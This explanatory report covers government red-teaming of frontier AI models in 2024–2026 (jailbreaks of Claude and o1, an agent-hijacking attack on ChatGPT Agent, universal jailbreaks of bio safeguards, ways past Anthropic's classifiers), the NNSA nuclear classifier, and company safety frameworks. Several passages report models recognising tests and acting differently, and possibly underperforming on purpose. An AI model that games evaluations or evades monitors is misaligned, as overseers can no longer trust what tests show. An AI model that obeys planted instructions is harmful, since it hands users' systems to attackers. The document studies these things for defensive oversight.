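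The clearest result was that jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, could get past Claude's safeguards. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that CAISI tried worked. AISI could routinely get past the safeguards using public jailbreaks and some of its own. NIST noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

Anthropic released the model anyway. That was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now, because models have since become more capable and their safeguards matter more. An attacker gains little by breaking the safeguards of a model that can't do much more harm than its competitors, and NIST added that companies have other ways to prevent misuse.

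### What the testers refused to conclude

In the full report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against taking their results as an indication that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They repeated the warning for o1 and gave specific reasons.

The testers had the models for a limited time and expected users to find better ways later to get results from Claude and defeat its safeguards. They spent much less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person for the same work, so someone with a bigger budget might get more out of them. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers wrote software to help it recover from errors, but AISI still couldn't say how good o1 might be at hacking under the best conditions. This version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release.

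The tests covered only part of the danger. Most of AISI's hacking tasks required the skills of an apprentice or less. Only two required an expert's skills, and none required those of a government's hacking team. AISI could therefore learn whether o1 might replace a junior hacker, but not how much it might help a foreign intelligence service.

### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and AISI. In 2025 the testers spent months attacking the companies' defences, and the companies repaired the weaknesses while the testing continued. This differed from 2024, when the testers mostly measured what finished models could do.

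One of the systems CAISI tested was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that can browse websites and use a computer on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

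CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. (This is OpenAI's account. *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, from the security news site CyberScoop, attributes the belief to OpenAI's engineers.) The team then combined the conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack worked about 50% of the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

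This attack required expertise in both conventional security and AI, so specialists in only one might have missed it. CAISI's team had both, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI described the attacker, the product and the harm behind the 50% figure, but it didn't give the number of attempts or explain what the "certain circumstances" were. Five successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, while 500 in 1,000 would narrow the range to between 47% and 53%. The difference hardly mattered for OpenAI's decision, because an attacker could have tried the method on many users, so even a 19% success rate would have justified an urgent repair. But the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to compare ChatGPT Agent with a competitor's product or check later whether it had become safer.

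### AISI's work on biological safeguards

OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its safety framework. That decision required safeguards good enough to keep the risk of severe harm low. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document that accompanied the product, describes them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitored all of the product's traffic, and could ban users who kept making such requests.

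AISI began attacking these safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different dangerous requests. These are worse than a trick that gets one answer, because making a weapon involves many steps and an attacker would need help with more than one.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off particular defences so that AISI could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

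AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including attacks that the monitors missed and configuration problems that let harmful material in or out of the product unchecked. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its filters. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI patched all of them before release. According to the article, this was the first known case of a government body directly helping to make a model safer.

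Some of these attacks would have been much harder for a criminal to find, because OpenAI had turned off account bans during the tests and the testers, unlike a criminal, could read the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

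### Weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check what goes into and comes out of a model. CAISI and AISI tested several versions, including some on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the weaknesses they found, which were of three broad kinds:

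- Text that misled the filters. Attackers could include statements or hidden instructions that caused an early version to let harmful material through. Anthropic patched this.
- Disguised requests. The testers found several ways to write a harmful request, or get a harmful answer, in a form that the filters didn't recognise. Anthropic improved its detection, and after one particularly sophisticated universal jailbreak it redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the single attack.
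- Attacks improved by machine. The testers built a system that started with a weak jailbreak and kept refining it until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

The redesign is the best evidence that the tests changed something important. A patch stops one attack, and an attacker can often get around it by varying the attack slightly. Anthropic changed the structure of its defences to try to stop a whole family of attacks at once. But it published no success rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

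Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave the testers prototypes, as well as models with none, some or all of their safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added defences. Anthropic also told them how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses it knew of and exactly which requests it meant to block. It was in touch with them daily during important phases.

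The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, whereas an ordinary user learns only whether the filter blocked a message. With the scores, a tester can tell which wordings came closer to getting through and work towards a successful attack step by step.

### How access changes what a test can establish

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into three parts: access to the model, background information about it, and time. If a tester asks a model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and gets nothing useful, all three affect what the tester can conclude.

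A tester who has only the product on sale cannot be sure why the model failed. The model may be unable to describe the procedure, it may be able to but have refused, or a filter may have removed the answer. Limits on how many questions a customer can ask may also prevent the tester from running enough trials.

Switching off the safeguards lets the tester see what the model does without them. Access to the model's written reasoning helps the tester distinguish a refusal from a case where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Charnock and colleagues still call this black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Testers can miss dangerous behavior because they can't try every possible input. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

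Grey-box access gives a tester a limited view inside the model. The tester may see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which makes it possible to estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The tester may also be able to train the model further on chosen data. If a small amount of training brings out the dangerous knowledge, the model's earlier failure to display that knowledge was misleading.

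White-box access lets testers examine and change a model's internal calculations. This may reveal abilities that questioning did not bring out, or signs that the model was deliberately performing badly. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried this on companies' closed models, so the evidence for its usefulness came from models with public weights.

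Background information helps the tester decide where to look and how to interpret the results. If a company discloses the hidden instructions it gives the model, the tester can check whether they caused a failure. A list of dangerous subjects in the training data helps the tester guess what the model might know. If the company shares its own test results, the tester can compare them with the new ones to find mistakes on either side. Sharing them can also make it harder for the company to publish only flattering results.

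Testers need time to use any of this. Charnock and colleagues found that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in the same month that it published its account of the collaboration, and AISI had less than a week to test the model.

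The parts can't fully replace one another. A complete description of the training data won't necessarily reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up only inside the model, and a thick file of documents is useless to someone with three days to read it. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three levels that combine them:

| Level | Access to the model | Background information | Time | When it might be enough |
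|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training and past tests, plus how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Small updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also detailed test methods and product settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Decisions on release that depend on the results |

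Charnock and colleagues cited the 2025 work on safeguards as an example of AL2, but it fits only partly. The testers had far more information than usual, and Anthropic's classifier scores count as grey-box access. However, neither company mentioned letting them train the models further or see word probabilities. The testers had the deep access they needed to attack safeguards, but may have had less access for measuring what the underlying models could do.

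Companies have reasons not to give everyone AL3. A tester with deep access could leak a method for getting past the safeguards, or learn enough from the model's probabilities to work out parts of its design. Company staff also have to supervise the work, and a long test may delay a release or cover a version the company has since changed. Charnock and colleagues thought that companies could manage most of these problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and systems that keep the weights on the company's own servers, and that they could readily provide AL2. CAISI and AISI's experience supports this view, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave government testers some of their most sensitive security information and then publicly recommended the practice.

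### Finding a flaw and showing that a model is safe

One successful attack proves that a flaw exists. CAISI showed that someone could take over a user's ChatGPT Agent session by carrying out such an attack, without needing a theory of how the agent would behave in general. OpenAI could then repeat the attack to check that its repair worked.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If testers send 300 randomly chosen harmful requests and the safeguards block every one, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such requests would get through. That could still be 10,000 out of a million. Even the 1% limit doesn't apply to real attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. They look for requests that work, share what they find and try methods the testers never thought of.

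This problem remains after a developer fixes the flaws that a test finds. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted that after AISI and others found weaknesses and OpenAI fixed them, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The seven patched attacks that AISI had found might be nearly all there were, or attacks might be so common that anyone who looked would find seven. To find out which is true, someone has to attack the repaired system and record how much work the next successful attack takes.

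In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government announced that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. This is real progress, and several hours of expert work may discourage a casual troublemaker, but it is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded group with months to spare.

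OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT Agent relied on banning dangerous users as well as on filters. The company argued that anyone making a biological weapon would need to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months, and that it would detect and ban such a person before severe harm occurred. AISI found that attacks set off many alarms, which supports the claim about detection. AI Lab Watch doubted the claim about bans, and OpenAI's own list of threats included people who use several accounts to avoid bans. AISI could hardly have settled this question, because it tested with the banning system turned off.

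A convincing case for safety would need evidence for each step in that argument: how often the filters fail, how quickly staff notice, and how often banned users get back in. It would also need an estimate of how much harm someone could do before being banned. Red-teaming can help measure how often the filters fail and can disprove claims about the other figures, but the company has to measure most of them in daily use. OpenAI kept its fuller internal report on the safeguards private because some details might help attackers, so the public could not see all the evidence for the argument.

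### Who publishes the results

In 2024, the institutes published long technical reports that included success rates for individual challenges. Outsiders could repeat the public parts of the tests and see that Claude's scores had changed between November and December. For the 2025 work, the public mainly has the companies' own accounts. AISI published a short statement that referred readers to the companies for the findings, and two weeks later NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same. The public also learned of AISI's favourable opinion of OpenAI's improved safeguards through OpenAI.

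The agreements are secret, so their terms on publication may be stricter or looser than this suggests. But a company that objects to a published result can refuse to provide its next model, so in practice the institutes need the company's consent to publish. There are good reasons to keep the details of an unpatched attack private, but they don't apply to the number of attempts, the length of the tests or the success rate after a repair, none of which would help an attacker much.

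Consent also affects which findings the public hears about. A company gains more from announcing that it fixed a flaw within a day of government experts finding it than from announcing a flaw it can't fix. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing an effective jailbreak that it was still working to fix. Outsiders can't tell whether the testers found problems that neither company mentioned, and the public has had even less information since CAISI stopped publishing its reports.

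Newer models have created further difficulties for testers. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. But cheema complained that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a tester who sees good behaviour can't tell how much of it will continue after the test.

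## The nuclear weapons filter built by Anthropic and the US government

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. CAISI and AISI had mostly looked for weaknesses in safeguards that companies designed themselves, whereas NNSA gave Anthropic knowledge it needed to design the safeguard.

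US law restricts access to much of what the government knows about making nuclear weapons, and a company needs special permission to hold that information. Testers without it can't check whether a model's answers about those secrets are correct. When OpenAI tested o1 for nuclear risks in 2024, it used no classified information and no "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. OpenAI concluded that o1 couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but warned that it couldn't assess certain steps and that a full evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

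The same ignorance makes it hard to write a good filter. A company could block every question about uranium, but that would also block legitimate questions from students, reactor engineers and people who work on arms control.

### How they built it

NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. In such a setting, officials can compare a model's answers with classified facts without showing those facts to the company.

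After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. As a hypothetical example, if only weapon designers cared about a certain property of a metal, an official could tell Anthropic to watch for questions about that property without explaining what designers do with it. The list still shows which subjects matter, and neither side has published it.

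Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the remaining steps. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works like an email spam filter. Testing it was difficult because NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example questions from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Finally, it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic.

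Anthropic thought that getting a security agency and a private company to work together under these restrictions was harder than the technical work. The synthetic questions solved this problem by letting each side check the other's work without seeing the information the other had to protect.

### What the test established

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it labelled 96.2% of all the questions correctly. There were more than 300 questions, according to an Anthropic spokesperson cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

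Anthropic didn't say how many of them were harmless, but its percentages are enough to work it out. Every mistake was a harmful question that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful questions and 3.8% of all the questions, so about 73% of the questions (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 315 questions in total, the results looked roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
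|---|---|---|
| 230 harmful questions | 218 | 12 |
| 85 harmless questions | 0 | 85 |

The classifier raised no false alarms on 85 harmless questions, which is a good result, but at 95% confidence the true false alarm rate could still be up to about 1 in 30. If the classifier flags a fraction *p* of harmless questions, the chance that it flags none of *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 85 questions, 3/*n* is about 3.5%.

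The figure for harmful questions is uncertain too. Twelve misses out of 230 are consistent with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 3% to 9%. (It's easy to confuse the two kinds of error. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, and later corrected this.)

These ranges account only for chance in a small sample. They are valid only if the test questions resembled the ones people really ask, and Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic questions were clearer examples than much of its real traffic. Axios also reported that Anthropic used the synthetic questions both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final test reused questions from training, the score would be too high. Anthropic called the testing preliminary and didn't say whether the last round used new questions.

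### False alarms on real traffic

In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier mistook some conversations about the news for attempts at misuse. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the tool correctly identified them as harmless.

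Anthropic reported that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic but did not give a false alarm rate for that traffic. That rate matters more than the 94.8% detection rate, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason.

Nobody has published the figures needed to work out how many of the flags are real, so the two rates in this example are assumed. Suppose that 1 question in 100,000 is harmful and that the classifier flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million questions, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches about 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 of the harmless questions. The chance that a flagged question is really harmful is therefore

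95 / (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.00095,

or about 1 in 1,000. Someone who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than four years of full-time work to get through them all, and would find 95 real cases. The limit from Anthropic's test, 3.5%, is even higher than the 1% in this example.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful questions, only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would make about half the flags real. But to establish a rate that low with the rule of three, Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 harmless questions without a false alarm.

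A second check is the practical way to deal with the false alarms. If Anthropic's summarization tool cleared 99% of them and kept all the real cases, about 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 real ones, and a small team could read them. The 99% figure is also assumed, but the example shows why Anthropic was right to emphasise combining several tools, and why the classifier is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to banning people automatically.

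Misses are harder to measure on real traffic, since nobody knows about the harmful conversations the classifier missed. Anthropic's best evidence is that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying questions sent during routine tests by some of its own red-teamers, who hadn't heard about the classifier. The test was fair in that they weren't trying to beat the classifier or help it, but for the same reason it provides little evidence about whether the classifier would catch a spy who knows that a filter exists. CAISI and AISI got past Anthropic's other classifiers by disguising their requests, and Anthropic hasn't published a similar attack on this one.

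As with biological weapons, someone designing a nuclear weapon would probably have to ask many questions. If the classifier had an independent 5.2% chance of missing each one, three in a row would get through only about once in 7,000 tries. But the misses probably aren't independent, because someone who finds a wording that works will use it again.

### The objection that nobody outside can check

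Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theater, according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none for the classifier to protect.

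A model might still be dangerous without knowing any secrets. It could collect scattered public facts, correct a user's calculations or explain why an experiment failed. But there are reasons to doubt that this would take anyone much closer to a bomb. Builders also need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. OpenAI's result for o1 also fits Khlaaf's view, though o1 is an old model and OpenAI lacked the information for a full test.

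NNSA had that information and has used it to test Claude. But in its February 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't publish the results of NNSA's evaluations. Anthropic doesn't run its own tests for nuclear risks, and NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". So the public doesn't know what risk NNSA found, and even Anthropic knows only part of it. NNSA later helped build a filter, which suggests that it thought the danger worth some effort. That is weak evidence of how much risk it found, because an agency might sensibly take an easy precaution against a very unlikely disaster.

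The indicators should stay secret because a weapons programme could use them to learn which words to avoid. A detailed account of where Claude did well should stay secret too. But publishing the number of harmless test questions, or the share of flags on real traffic that turned out to be false, wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. Khlaaf made a similar complaint about a later Anthropic announcement on computer security. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that the company gave no false-positive rates and that outside experts couldn't validate its claims.

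Some independent checks are also possible despite the secrecy. A security-cleared team from outside NNSA and Anthropic could attack the classifier and publish only a few numbers and a verdict. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, has done something similar with other dangers by testing public chatbots from outside. Its investigators developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

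### A partnership that either side can end

An AI company takes a risk by relying on one government agency for all its nuclear-risk testing, because it may fall out with the government. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, a dispute unrelated to the classifier.

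An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). It isn't clear whether the joint work continued. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would have trouble checking newer models or learning about new indicators.

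*Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Anthropic was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Such analysts can improve the company's judgement, but they can't share classified knowledge from earlier jobs.

Other developers could make up for some of this fragility by working with NNSA themselves. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build a similar safeguard with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily do so.

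It is unclear whether any other developer has adopted the classifier. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists nuclear weapons among the severe risks it covers. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that in early 2025 the company also agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories access to its models. But that agreement came months before Anthropic announced the classifier, and a company can recognise a risk without adopting a competitor's method of reducing it.

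### Would the method work for biology?

Biology is less suited to this method because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers. A company doesn't need a government list to learn which viruses are dangerous, and it can hire biologists to write test questions. For the Claude Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic ran no nuclear tests but many biological ones, including an uplift trial in which 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote plans for new biological workflows. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic published this result and added that the experts who judged the plans didn't broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

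Anthropic already had filters for biological weapons when it announced the nuclear one. A May 2025 report on its safeguards describes classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, with exemptions for some users. Anthropic needed the exemptions because a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as someone making a weapon. Reactor design and bomb design overlap too, but there are far more biologists than nuclear engineers, and biologists use dangerous organisms in ordinary research.

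False alarms are therefore a bigger problem in biology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards redirected many biological questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of redirected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Narrowing the filter can reduce such false alarms, but more dangerous requests will then get through.

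A company also cannot assume that anyone with scientific credentials is harmless. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. To tell them apart from other scientists, a reviewer would need to know who they were and what they were working on, as well as what they asked.

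Governments can still help build a filter for biological weapons. They know which groups have tried to make these weapons and which unpublished methods work, and they could turn some of that knowledge into indicators, as NNSA did. They could also test the filter with synthetic questions, without seeing customers' conversations. But a list of suspicious subjects would be less useful than it is for nuclear weapons, so developers would have to rely more on checking users' identities.

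## Reports that companies write about their own risks

Anthropic chose which facts about its nuclear classifier to publish, and nobody could make it publish the rest. Most public information about AI risks similarly comes from documents in which developers choose what to say about their own tests, safeguards and internal rules. The European Union began requiring some of these documents in August 2025. California followed, and New York will do so in January 2027.

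### The G7's questionnaire

The broadest voluntary scheme comes from the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and standards body with mostly rich member countries, to find out how companies were applying the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, launched it in February 2025, and publishes every response in full.

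Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe its 39 questions, which fall into seven sections:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages those risks and keeps its information secure;
3. what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it tells people that they are dealing with AI or looking at something AI made;
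6. what research on safety it does or pays for;
7. what it does to benefit society.

Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round in April 2025. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises what they reported about themselves. Developers of the most capable models said they had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms described more advanced ways of evaluating risks to society as a whole. Most organisations said they told users when AI was involved, but few reported using watermarks or similar tools.

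Several participants found the exercise useful internally because their technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. That benefit is probably real, whether or not anyone outside believes the answers. Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty. They had a point, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But if readers can't tell good practices from bad ones, as Bogen and colleagues noted, a company with better practices gains little from reporting them.

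### One question, two answers

The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and OpenAI published their answers on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a one-sentence answer that refers the reader to a section of the company's website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives an answer several paragraphs long. OpenAI explained that a model rated "High" for capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that a model rated "Critical" needs them before the company develops it any further. It classified risks as acceptable, in need of reduction or unacceptable, and listed eight areas that it watches, from cyberattacks to privacy.

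OpenAI's answer is much more useful to someone reading the questionnaire, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI manages risk better. OpenAI didn't say how much risk it considers acceptable or how it decides that safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic's website may have contained just as much information. But Anthropic can edit its website at any time, so the OECD's copy of its answer doesn't preserve what the company was telling people in April 2025.

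Another question, which allows only yes or no, is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Both companies answered yes. The answers are easy to compare, but they don't show which incidents the companies studied or what they changed afterwards.

Bogen and colleagues found the same problems across the 24 reports available by late November 2025. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most didn't distinguish current practices from plans. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. These problems were partly due to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something.

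The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has more tick-box questions, each followed by space for an explanation, and new questions about AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The list of pledges (OECD, 2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Google, though either could still take part. By September, 31 organisations had submitted reports, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

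With the help of the tick boxes, OECD's *Governing agentic AI* could report that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that the agent can reach. That is worrying after a year in which agents broke into other companies' computers, because an agent's connections largely determine how much damage it can do. However, the OECD counted only what organisations described, and some of the other 18 may do more than they wrote down.

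The OECD staff who receive a report check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't check whether the answers are true. They can remove an organisation from the public list if its answers turn out to be inaccurate, but somebody else would have to discover that.

### The Seoul commitments

A safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks, is more specific than an answer to the G7. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later.

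The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company couldn't keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or release that model at all. The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, except where doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They would share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

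At its best, a framework works as a chain of if-then rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company decides to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people. It then needs a measurable warning sign, which might be that novices who use the model complete a key laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. If a model crosses that line, its safeguards must meet a measurable standard, such as withstanding expert red-teamers for at least 200 hours. If the safeguards fail, the company stops. An outsider who had these numbers and the test results could tell whether the company had kept its word.

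Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Because these six had promised to publish a document by a certain date, anyone could see that they had missed the deadline.

### How twelve frameworks scored

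Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned those industries' practices into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. One criterion was whether the company stated the maximum risk it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%. A framework got 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, 25% if it covered part of it, and 50% if it covered it moderately well. One researcher first scored three of the groups, a second scored the fourth, and two others reviewed all the scores. The researchers published a quotation or reason for every score, so readers can dispute particular judgements.

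Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. xAI and Nvidia got 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The last column of this table shows what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion from whichever competitor had it:

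| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

On this scale, an overall median of 18% means that a typical framework covers most subjects, but mostly in vague terms. The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because companies don't need new science to appoint a risk officer or arrange an internal audit. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer. By contrast, even the best risk analysis practices combined scored only 28%, which suggests that nobody in the industry analyses risks well yet.

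No company scored above 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Several companies measured their models' danger relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow and still say they have added no risk.

The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They disclosed a conflict of interest, as their own organisation had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The rankings also depend on what each assessment measures. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this one, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attributed such differences to their focus on explicit written promises, whereas other assessments also count things like safety research.

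A company can also write a good framework and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. An earlier draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but setting thresholds in advance should make such changes difficult.

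### Vague promises to inform governments

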